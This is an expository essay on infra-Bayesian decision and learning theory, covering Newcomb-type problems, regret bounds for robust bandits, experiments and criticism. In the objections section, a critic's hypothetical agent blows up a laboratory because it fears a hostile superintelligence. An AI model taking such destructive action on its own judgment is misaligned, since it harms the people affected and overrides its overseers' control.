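| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so conditioning them separately leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If saying "heads" after heads earned 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS, the best plan would still be to say "tails" every time, but the updated agent would abandon it and say "heads", because the worst case would be 0.1 instead of 0.

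The agent has forgotten how well it would have done if the coin had landed tails. In that case it would have said "tails", which adds 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it keeps these amounts, its calculation after heads is as follows.

- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 · 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.25.
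- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5.

These are the values in the table, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

An infradistribution represents a belief as a set of pairs (m, b). The measure m is like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1, and b is an amount of utility that the agent has already secured in the branches that did not happen. The value of a utility function f is the minimum of m(f) + b over all the pairs, where m(f) is the sum of f weighted by m. The set must be closed and convex and satisfy some technical conditions. A credal set is the special case in which every m has a total of 1 and every b is 0.

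To update on an event, the agent deletes the part of m outside the event and adds the utility it would have received there to b. It then shifts and rescales all the pairs together, so that a utility of 0 everywhere has the value 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere has the value 1. In the example, the agent subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. Saying "heads" then has the value 0 and saying "tails" has the value 0.5, so their order is unchanged.

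The agent does not rescale each pair separately, because that would erase the evidence against distributions that gave the observation a low probability. If one distribution gave it a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, both would be rescaled to a total of 1. But without b, leaving them unscaled would be no better. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the second distribution could contribute at most 0.01, so Murphy would tend to choose it simply because the observation had been improbable. The b term corrects this by adding the utility from the other 99 percent of cases.

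The weights on different laws change in a similar way. The agent multiplies each weight by the difference between the law's values for the best and worst possible outcomes after the observation. In the example, this is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For a single probability distribution, the difference is the probability of the observation, so the rule reduces to Bayes's rule. In general, the difference measures how much the outcome after the observation can still change the law's value, and if it is zero, the law's weight becomes zero.

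In exchange, the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its utility function and on what it would have done otherwise. A commenter asked why an agent that has seen heads should care about the opinion of its past self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes's rule, and that regret bounds evaluate a policy from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to satisfy them should stay consistent with that standpoint. This is a good reason for a designer who wants to prove a theorem about a machine, but it is less convincing as an account of what the agent ought to believe once it has seen the coin. Kosoy also allows that an agent should sometimes trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning, for example after learning the results of computations.

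### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Omega, here a perfect predictor, has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect given that one has chosen it, and recommends taking only the opaque box.

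Assuming the worst favors taking one box only if the agent's law encodes Omega's accuracy. If the law allowed the opaque box to be full or empty regardless of the choice, taking one box would be worth $0 in the worst case and taking both would be worth $1,000, so an infra-Bayesian agent would take both.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) does this by letting probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction.

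1. Murphy picks Omega's prediction, and the opaque box is full or empty accordingly.
2. If the agent acts as predicted, it receives the contents.
3. If the agent does anything else, all the probability disappears.

Gelb measures outcomes by loss, with 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. Murphy tries to maximize the expected loss. Probability that has disappeared adds nothing to the loss, so Murphy can't gain by making a false prediction.

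| The agent takes | Loss if Omega predicted one box | Loss if Omega predicted both | Highest loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opaque box only | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 | $1,000 |

The agent takes only the opaque box. Kosoy and Appel first got the same result with the "Nirvana trick", in which the agent receives an enormous reward if it contradicts the prediction, so Murphy makes sure it never does. Appel writes that the trick once seemed a "weird hack" but turned out to follow from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

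As Gelb notes, the law is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a full box and taking both leads to an empty one. A Bayesian with that environment as a hypothesis would also take one box. The calculation therefore won't persuade someone who believes that the contents are fixed before the choice, because the law already assumes that the contents correspond to the choice. The calculation matters for learning, because an agent that meets the problem repeatedly and has this law among its hypotheses can keep its regret low only by learning to take one box.

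Two further problems distinguish the infra-Bayesian rule from both of its rivals. In the first, there is a 1 percent chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't. An agent that pays loses 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars on average, and one that refuses loses 10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that there are no termites, while causal decision theory and the infra-Bayesian rule recommend refusing.

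The other problem is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 · 10,000 − 0.5 · 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, but the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

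The rule fails, however, on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. An agent with that policy should get $1,000,000. But Murphy can pick the opposite prediction, which leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can never contradict the prediction. Under every policy it expects an empty box, and the best it can do is take the $1,000.

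This version violates a condition that Gelb calls pseudocausality. Roughly, the condition requires any inferior policy to differ from the optimal one in some situation that can arise under the inferior policy. She states a theorem that if a repeated problem satisfies the condition, the best loss under the law converges to the best loss in the problem itself as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Noise can also remove the difficulty. If Omega fills the box 1 percent of the time when it predicts that the agent will take both, an agent that would leave the $1,000 behind sometimes contradicts a false prediction. The probability that Murphy can make that prediction for 500 rounds without a contradiction is only 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent.

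Gelb regards the infra-Bayesian rule as an approximation to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output that would be best for its decision procedure to produce. Functional decision theory gives the best answer in all of these problems, including the transparent one, but she considers the infra-Bayesian rule better defined because a learning agent could run it as code. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* (2022) asked why not combine Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looks best under its prior. Such an agent would also take one box, refuse the blackmailer and pay the mugger. The reply was that the main advantage of infra-Bayesianism is realizability. These problems do not demonstrate that advantage, because each is simple enough for a Bayesian to describe exactly.

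### Objections to assuming the worst

A reader of Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy's introduction remarked that in the worst case he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he doesn't choose his policies on that basis. Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable". One of its laws can limit the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this law holds and plan accordingly. If the odd bits in the earlier sequence were usually 1, a more specific law could describe this pattern. The agent could test that law with an occasional bet and stop betting if it kept losing.

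Hopeless laws don't affect the agent's choices either. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to a law under which life goes on as usual, and 0.05 to a law under which anything might happen, including a meteor that kills everyone. Every policy is worth 0 under the second law, so a policy worth v under the first is worth 0.95 · v overall, and the agent ranks its policies as if there were no meteor. If calling one's parents were still worth 0.1 under the second law, the call would add 0.005 to the total, and the agent would call only if doing so reduced the value under the first law by less than about 0.0053.

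But if a single law left it open whether the meteor will come, Murphy would always send it, and the agent would do little except call its parents. Appel accepts this. The agent's caution therefore depends on how its prior divides its ignorance between probabilities of laws and ambiguity within them. Another critic imagined an agent that understands most of physics but not one kind of particle. It might suspect that data from an experiment had turned a badly secured computer into a hostile superintelligence, and blow up the laboratory. Kosoy replied that the agent has a prior over laws and does not start out completely ignorant. This answers the objection if the prior gives enough weight to a law that rules out the takeover, but somebody has to design that prior, and the worst-case rule doesn't help them do it.

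Kosoy has the agent assume the worst because this provides guarantees. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's laws, and the agent can learn the class to which the law belongs, then in the long run it does at least as well as the law guarantees. David Matolcsi, who reviewed the theory critically in 2023, doubts that these guarantees are worth much. An agent that assumed the best would have no comparable guarantee, though Kosoy agrees that it would behave in the same way on Newcomb's problem if it received an infinite penalty for contradicting Omega. In the sequence of 100 bits, it would expect to win all fifty of its bets on the odd positions, and it might lose them all.

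A more serious rival is minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose regret is smallest in the worst case. Kosoy says it reduces to the worst-case rule for utility if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In a discussion of Gelb's article, a commenter compared the infra-Bayesian rule with a weighted form of minimax regret proposed by Halpern and Leung. The reply was that minimizing regret in this way does not combine well with learning. The closest existing theory concerns bandits whose rewards an adversary chooses, and its notion of regret becomes intractable once actions also change the state of the world.

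Kosoy has also mentioned an unpublished theorem about guarantees in general. It concerns a list of increasingly strict requirements, each of which sets how much expected utility a policy must achieve in every environment. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions, a policy that meets the strictest achievable requirement is always the best response to Murphy for some law. If so, a designer who wants guarantees of this kind loses nothing by using the worst-case rule, but would still have to decide which guarantees to want.

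Infradistributions are also related to risk aversion. Each one is equivalent to a concave way of valuing gambles, meaning that a mixture of two gambles is worth at least the average of their values. (The valuation must also meet other conditions, such as never giving a lower value to a gamble that pays more in every case.) Any agent that values gambles this way acts as if it were facing Murphy. One commenter worried that this confuses belief with taste, since an agent's beliefs should depend on the facts, however much it dislikes risk. Kosoy replied that a credal set does express a claim about the facts, namely that the true distribution is in the set. Under a more general infradistribution, the agent is guaranteed an amount of utility that depends on the true distribution. This explains what such a belief claims, but a merely timid agent could still have the same infradistribution as one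 that is well informed about a dangerous world.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the worst-case rule for a single choice from a set of axioms. The agent's pessimism comes from an axiom about hedging, which requires a person who is indifferent between two gambles to consider a coin toss between them at least as good as either. Suppose every ball in an urn is red or black, in completely unknown proportions. A ticket that pays $1 if a red ball is drawn is worth nothing in the worst case, and so is the same ticket on black, but a fair coin toss between the two is worth 50 cents. Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst, generally violates this axiom. Kosoy conjectures that the infra-Bayesian framework, which deals with sequences of decisions, can also be characterized by axioms. This has not been proved, so for agents that learn, the case for assuming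 the worst still depends mainly on the guarantees.

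## What has been proved about infra-Bayesian learning

Most of the guarantees concern robust bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options while an adversary controls part of what happens. Kosoy introduced the game in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

### The robust bandit game

Learning theorists call the options arms, after the levers of slot machines. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the number of rounds T, and the reward r(x, y) for getting outcome y from arm x. It also has a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns to every arm x a credal set h(x) of outcome distributions. Before the first round, the adversary picks the true hypothesis h* and keeps it secret. Each round goes as follows.

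1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary remembers everything and can change its behavior at any time, as long as it stays within h*. The value of an arm is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its credal set, and V* is the highest value that any arm has under h*. The regret is

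R_T = T · V* − E[total reward over T rounds].

The learner therefore competes with someone who knows h* but doesn't know what the adversary will do.

Suppose the only hypothesis is that arm A has a mean reward anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 and arm B has a mean reward of exactly 0.5. In the worst case, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.5, so V* is 0.5. A learner that always chooses B earns 0.5 · T on average and has zero regret. Its regret is still zero if A would have given a reward of 0.9 in every round, although the learner then misses an average of 400 units of reward over 1,000 rounds.

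Adding a second hypothesis, under which A's mean reward lies between 0.8 and 0.9, changes this. If A's reward is always 0.9, both hypotheses are true, and always choosing B has a regret of 0.3 · T relative to the second. A learner with low regret for both hypotheses therefore has to try A. It could play A for at least 100 rounds, then switch permanently to B if A's average reward is ever below 0.65. If the second hypothesis is true, the average is very unlikely to fall that far. If only the first is true, the adversary can give rewards of 0.9 for a while and then 0.4, but the learner switches to B while its average is still about 0.65, which is more than B would have given. The learner loses the most if the adversary gives 0.4 from the start, but even then it loses only about 0.1 · 100 = 10 compared with always choosing B, however large T is.

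Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that if a learner has low regret for every hypothesis in its class, its average reward comes close to or exceeds what the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. This guarantee is strong only if the class contains a true hypothesis that rules out many possibilities.

When there are few arms, older algorithms already do better than this. In an adversarial bandit, an adversary chooses the rewards freely, and the Exp3 algorithm earns nearly as much as the best single arm would have earned. The best arm under h* earns at least V* per round whatever the adversary does, so Exp3 also has low regret, of order √T, in the robust game. In the example, it would find A when A's reward is 0.9, without needing the second hypothesis. But its regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so it doesn't help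 when there are infinitely many.

### Infinitely many arms

Kosoy illustrates the need for a new theory with a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential neighborhood to the beach, another from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The arms are the possible timings, the outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, a driver meets it red half the time and then waits 15 seconds on average, so the average wait is 7.5 seconds.

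The total number of trips to the beach and the cinema has a fixed but unknown mean, and so does the number of trips on the third road. The split between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films, and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the two means but not the split. In the worst case, all the beach and cinema trips go to the place with the longer wait, so the best timing of the lights makes the two waits equal. The learner can find this timing by estimating the two means, without predicting where people will go.

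Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that each arm has fixed odds, which is false here. Algorithms for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms allow the rewards to change, but they require similar arms to have similar rewards within each round. That may not hold here either, because drivers might change their habits abruptly once a red light exceeds some length. Kosoy requires only that the credal sets depend on the arm in a regular way, and proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

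The theorem covers hypotheses that constrain the distribution of outcomes by linear equations, as in the traffic example. As Appel and Kosoy restate it, the bound is of order

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W · T),

where Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses and W is roughly the number of equations. The size of R depends on how sensitive the equations are to small errors. The number s is small if the distributions that satisfy the equations meet the edge of the space of all distributions at a shallow angle, in which case a small error in the equations can move the worst case a long way. With s = 0.01, the bound is about fifty times as large as with s = 1. The numbers of arms and outcomes don't appear in it at all.

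### A coefficient for what is learnable

Appel and Kosoy then looked for a theory covering any class of hypotheses. They built on work by Foster and colleagues, who had shown that, for ordinary hypotheses, the decision-estimation coefficient nearly determines how low the regret can be. An action can be useful because it earns a reward or because it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A learner does badly if its actions do neither, which happens when a different action would be better under some hypothesis that predicts the same observations as the learner's current estimate. The coefficient measures how much reward the learner can lose per round in this way when it chooses its actions as well as possible.

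In the robust version, M̄ is the learner's estimate, p is its distribution over actions a, and μ is a weighting of the hypotheses M, with total weight at most 1. Appel and Kosoy define

dec_ε(H, M̄) = min_p max_μ E[V_M − f(a)], where μ must satisfy E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here V_M is the highest worst-case reward of any action under M, and f(a) is the reward that the estimate predicts for a. D is the distance from the estimate's prediction to the nearest distribution that M allows. If the estimate predicts a mean of 0.8 and M allows any distribution with a mean between 0.7 and 0.9, D is zero, because the world could behave as estimated and still satisfy M. The weights make the cutoff gradual, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, at half weight.

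The algorithm's regret is at most about 2T · dec_ε(H) + α, where ε = √(β/T). Here dec_ε(H) is the coefficient for the least favorable estimate, β bounds the total error of the estimates, and α bounds how far they overestimate the rewards. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε and β grows only logarithmically, the first term grows roughly as √T.

The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Every hypothesis is a bettor with some initial wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep getting richer, but no bettor can hold more than the total. This limits the total error to ln(2N/δ) for N hypotheses, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure, the limit is about 19. An additional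 bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than predicted, because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if an arm's reward is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is too high but still consistent with the true hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but it does not match the upper bound. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for instance, the best possible regret lies between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4), apart from the regret due to estimation. For classes that the learner can estimate well enough, the two bounds still determine whether any algorithm achieves a regret of order T^q with q < 1.

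For linear robust bandits, the new method replaces Z² with Z, so with 100 dimensions the bound is a hundred times smaller. The other application is to robust Markov decision processes, in which each action in each state leads to a credal set of distributions over the reward and the next state, and the process restarts after every episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is of order H · √(S³ · A · T), whereas the best earlier bound was of order H² · (S · A)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). One factor of H in the earlier bound is due to a weaker assumption about rewards. If we leave out that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷ · A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

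### Learning what can happen

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, leaves rewards aside and asks how quickly a learner can find out what a law permits. A hypothesis h now assigns to each situation x a set h(x) of labels that may occur. The learner predicts a set α and then sees the actual label y. The prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

Suppose the learner is reading a Python program and predicting the next character. After "2=", the only legal character is another "=". After "2==", a digit or a letter is legal, but "#" is not. Under the second half of the condition, it is also a mistake to include characters that the law forbids, because otherwise a learner could avoid ever excluding the true character by always allowing every character on the keyboard.

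Kosoy proves that if there are finitely many labels, every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups, according to the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds. That number stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. The √N group does not exist in the classical theory, where each situation has one correct label.

To see where √N comes from, suppose the label can be 0 or 1 at each of n positions, except for one secret position where it is always 1. The adversary asks about the first position up to n times. As long as the learner predicts {0, 1}, the adversary shows a 1. If this continues all n rounds, the first position may be the secret one, in which case the learner has made n mistakes without noticing. If the learner predicts {1} instead, the adversary shows a 0, which is a mistake, and moves on to the next position.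 Either way, the adversary can force about n mistakes in n² rounds, or about 100 in 10,000.

The same thing happens in "apple tasting", an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. Kosoy shows that this is essentially a special case of her setting. Her setting is simpler than robust bandits because the hypotheses contain sets of labels instead of sets of distributions. She assumes that the true law is in the class, and reports that classical methods don't seem to work without this assumption. The algorithm that makes the fewest mistakes compares every possible set of labels in every round, which means more than a million sets when there are 20 labels.

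### An efficient learner

A regret bound is of little use if the learner needs centuries to choose an arm. Kosoy's thesis and her paper with Appel left this problem open for linear robust bandits. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a version in which both the computing time and the regret are under control. The arms are the points of one ball and the outcomes are the points of another, in any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis requires the mean outcome y of arm x to satisfy

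C · y + B · x + d = 0,

where the learner doesn't know the matrices B and C or the vector d. The solutions also must not merely graze the edge of the ball of outcomes.

If we combine the arm and the mean outcome into one vector w = (1, x, y), the equation means that w lies in a flat subspace. The learner has to discover this subspace, or at least the directions in it that the adversary uses. If observations were exact, it could collect these directions one by one. Because outcomes are noisy, it instead keeps an ellipsoid that starts as a tiny ball and grows in the directions the learner has seen. The simpler of the paper's two algorithms works in blocks of n rounds.

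1. For each arm, the learner considers the mean outcomes whose vectors lie in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, the learner selects it. Otherwise, it selects the arm with the highest worst-case reward over these outcomes.
3. It plays the selected arm for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the vector for the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

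The ellipsoid leaves out whatever the adversary has not yet done, so the learner underestimates how bad the worst case is and chooses its arm optimistically. If a block's average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the reward was about as high as the learner expected, and so at least about V*. If it lies outside, the reward may have been low, but the learner has discovered a new direction in which to stretch the ellipsoid. Each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume can't grow forever, so the number of such blocks grows only like log n.

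An average of n outcomes has an error of about 1/√n, so an ordinary block adds about √n to the regret, and all T/n blocks add about T/√n. Each block that stretches the ellipsoid can add up to n. The total regret is lowest when n is about T^(2/3), and is then also of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of roughly 10,000, apart from constants and logarithms.

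The better algorithm decides after each round whether to end the block. It recomputes the average and lets p be the squared size of the average's vector, on a scale that gives the ellipsoid's surface the value 1. The block ends as soon as n · p reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds in the block so far. A large p therefore ends the block almost at once, and a small p only after many rounds. When the learner compares arms, it also considers outcomes outside the ellipsoid, but adds a penalty of √T · p to their rewards so that they count as less bad. The regret is then of order √T, or roughly 1,000 for a million rounds. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have the same limit.

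Most of the computational difficulty lies in choosing the arm, which requires a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the minimum into a maximum. This leaves a quadratic problem with a few quadratic constraints, and Bienstock showed how to solve such problems to high precision in polynomial time.

Any of three small changes to the setting makes the problem NP-hard: letting the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional analogue of a triangle) instead of a ball, letting the arms form a general polytope, or letting the hypothesis, the arm and the outcome multiply each other in the equations. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. I think the simplex result matters most for applications, because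 the probabilities of any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication and observes which of three symptoms occur, giving eight possible outcomes. The new algorithm doesn't cover this problem, though the general hardness result doesn't show that this particular problem is hard.

The proofs are recent, and AI models had a large part in them. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves. They gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which improved the bound to √T. They also had AI models draft the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of feedback.

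### Experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. The agent stores its belief as a finite list of pairs (m, b), updates the pairs by the infra-Bayesian rule, and picks the policy with the best worst case from a list of candidates. All the paper's environments are stateless, so actions don't affect later rounds.

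As a first check, the agent was given a belief with no ambiguity in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, it chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

In another test, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which at worst loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while always choosing the first can lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would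 also have chosen the second arm.

The last experiment combined learning with ambiguity. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues call this a trap, although it has no effect on later rounds. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not. The table shows regret relative to the best policy for the actual world, for agents that always take the action that looks best.

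| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds it did about a hundred times worse than the Bayesian. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. Each run seems to have had 100 rounds, so the agent hardly ever played the better arm. It couldn't learn that the better arm was safe by playing the worse one, because the worse arm behaves the same in both kinds of world. This behavior is nearly perfect by the definition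 of regret for robust bandits, for the same reason that always choosing B was in the first example.

### Matolcsi's criticism

Matolcsi, who also wrote a critical review of infra-Bayesianism, published a technical study of its guarantees in 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He asks whether an agent that has learned its hypothesis class also behaves sensibly in environments that the class doesn't describe. He concludes that the general guarantees are "pretty weak", although the theory may bring us closer to an answer.

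Suppose one of two actions always gives the agent a loss of 1 and the other always gives a loss of 0. A classical agent whose hypotheses are all ordinary bandits might take the first action for as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and never again afterward. Its regret is tiny under any of its hypotheses, because the alternation soon stops. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent incurs a loss of 1 at every step.

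An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are robust bandits can have the same flaw. Suppose that observing a 1 adds 3 to its loss. If a law lets Murphy keep the alternation going, it also lets Murphy produce a 1 every time. The agent then loses 3 per round, compared with 2.5 under the alternating pattern (1.5 from the observations and 1 from the action). Murphy therefore has no reason to exploit the flaw, and it adds nothing to the regret.

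A law that only partly describes the world can remove such a flaw. Matolcsi considers a sequence with a 1 at every position that is not divisible by a square greater than 1, and a 0 everywhere else. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes it exactly, so a classical agent that uses only such hypotheses can have a costly habit that this sequence triggers. But a simple law can require a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leave the other positions open. Under this law, Murphy can impose a 1 in two thirds of the rounds, which costs 2 per round with the costs above. If the agent had the habit, Murphy could produce the original sequence, in which about 61 percent of the digits are 1, and the cost per round would be 0.61 · 3 + 1, or about 2.8. This is more than 2, so an agent with low regret under this law can't have the habit.

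The guarantee then depends on whether the agent's laws fit well enough. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It avoids the stove as long as the rest of its life goes about as badly as its laws allow. But if the rain stops and it finds a coin, and none of its laws allows for so much good luck, the agent is not guaranteed to avoid the stove.

Kosoy's reply to the reader who worried about having a stroke suggests fixing this with a law that limits how badly the rest of the world can go. Matolcsi objects that such laws need a time frame. A law might require at least one good observation in every 100 rounds, but if good and bad spells keep getting longer, every law of that form is eventually false. A law about the average over the agent's whole life would avoid this problem, but the agent might have to spend half its life testing it.

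The later theorems don't answer this objection. The hypotheses in a robust bandit constrain each round separately, so if an arm gives no reward for a month and 0.9 for the rest of the year, the hypothesis that its mean is always at least 0.4 is false, however high the yearly average. Faster rates don't help either, because Matolcsi's examples concern what low regret implies, not how soon an agent achieves it. He is also right that the theory adds little in simple cases, because Exp3 gives a stronger guarantee when there are few arms. But Kosoy's theorem gives a guarantee for problems like the traffic lights, where the classical guarantees don't apply because there are infinitely many arms and people react unpredictably.

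### From bandits to a continuing world

In a bandit, no mistake lowers what the learner can earn later, because the best arm is still available in the next round and worth at least V*. In most situations people care about, mistakes can reduce what is achievable later. The result for robust Markov decision processes allows actions to have consequences, but only until the end of the episode. An AI that acts in one world without resets has a single episode, and for T = 1 the bound is larger than all the reward the AI could lose.

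The learner must also be able to see the state, which excludes the password game with its 30 binary digits. If the state is what is on the screen, there are about two billion states, and the bound grows as S^(3/2), where S is the number of states. If the state is whether the digits so far are correct, there are few states, but the player can't see which one the game is in.

Matolcsi's technical post reports a more general theorem by Kosoy for a single unending life with hidden states. The theorem shows that an agent can learn any class of laws with finitely many states if, under each law, it can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever Murphy does. The average regret then goes to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

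The condition rules out traps, and it is stricter than the corresponding condition for ordinary environments because the agent must be able to recover from mistakes whatever Murphy does. If a law leaves open whether a person will ever forgive an insult, Murphy can make sure they never do, and the theorem no longer applies. Laws that leave more open make it easier for a small agent to represent a complicated world, but they also give Murphy more ways to make a mistake permanent.

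## Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The theorems about learning keep AIXI's Cartesian privilege, named after Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. The agent's hypotheses describe its own inputs, whereas physicists look for the simplest description of a world in which no observer has a special place.

To predict its inputs from the laws of physics, an agent also needs a rule that specifies which part of the universe is the agent, how the state of that part becomes an observation, and how an action changes the universe. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) calls this a bridge rule. For a robot, the rule would have to locate the camera in the universe and describe how light falling on it becomes pixel values. Kosoy and Appel think it likely that specifying the bridge rule takes more bits than specifying the laws of physics.

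### Odd hypotheses about oneself

Some events are simple to describe in terms of an agent's inputs but very complicated to describe in terms of physics, such as every pixel of its camera turning black. Suppose it takes 20 bits to modify a hypothesis so that observations follow a different rule after this event. AIXI then gives the modified hypothesis about a millionth of the original's weight, and no amount of data from an uncovered camera changes the ratio. There are many such hypotheses, with different predictions for what happens next, and their weights add up. The agent is therefore far less sure than it should be that throwing a towel over its camera won't change the laws of physics. In the language of particles and fields, the same exception would have to include a description of the camera. If that took 10,000 bits, the modified hypothesis would have its weight reduced by a factor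 of 2^10,000.

A Cartesian agent also has no reason to expect to be a robot rather than a clump of dust in outer space, since it takes about as many bits to pick out either. Nor can it ask where it came from. People count it in favor of the theory of evolution that it explains why they exist, and they use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. For AIXI, its own existence is an axiom, so there is nothing to explain. (Bridge rules also make it easier for a hostile simulation to look like the simplest explanation of the agent's inputs.)

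Kosoy and Appel argue that a few thousand extra bits matter more for practical algorithms than for Solomonoff's method. Solomonoff's method needs only about as many wrong predictions as the true hypothesis has bits, and a camera delivers that much data almost at once. But in Russo and Van Roy's regret bound, the time needed to reach a given regret grows with the square of the entropy, so ten times as many bits can mean a hundred times as long. In password games, the growth is exponential. Even a few mistakes can come at the worst moment, as in the towel example, where the data can't separate the hypotheses until the camera goes dark.

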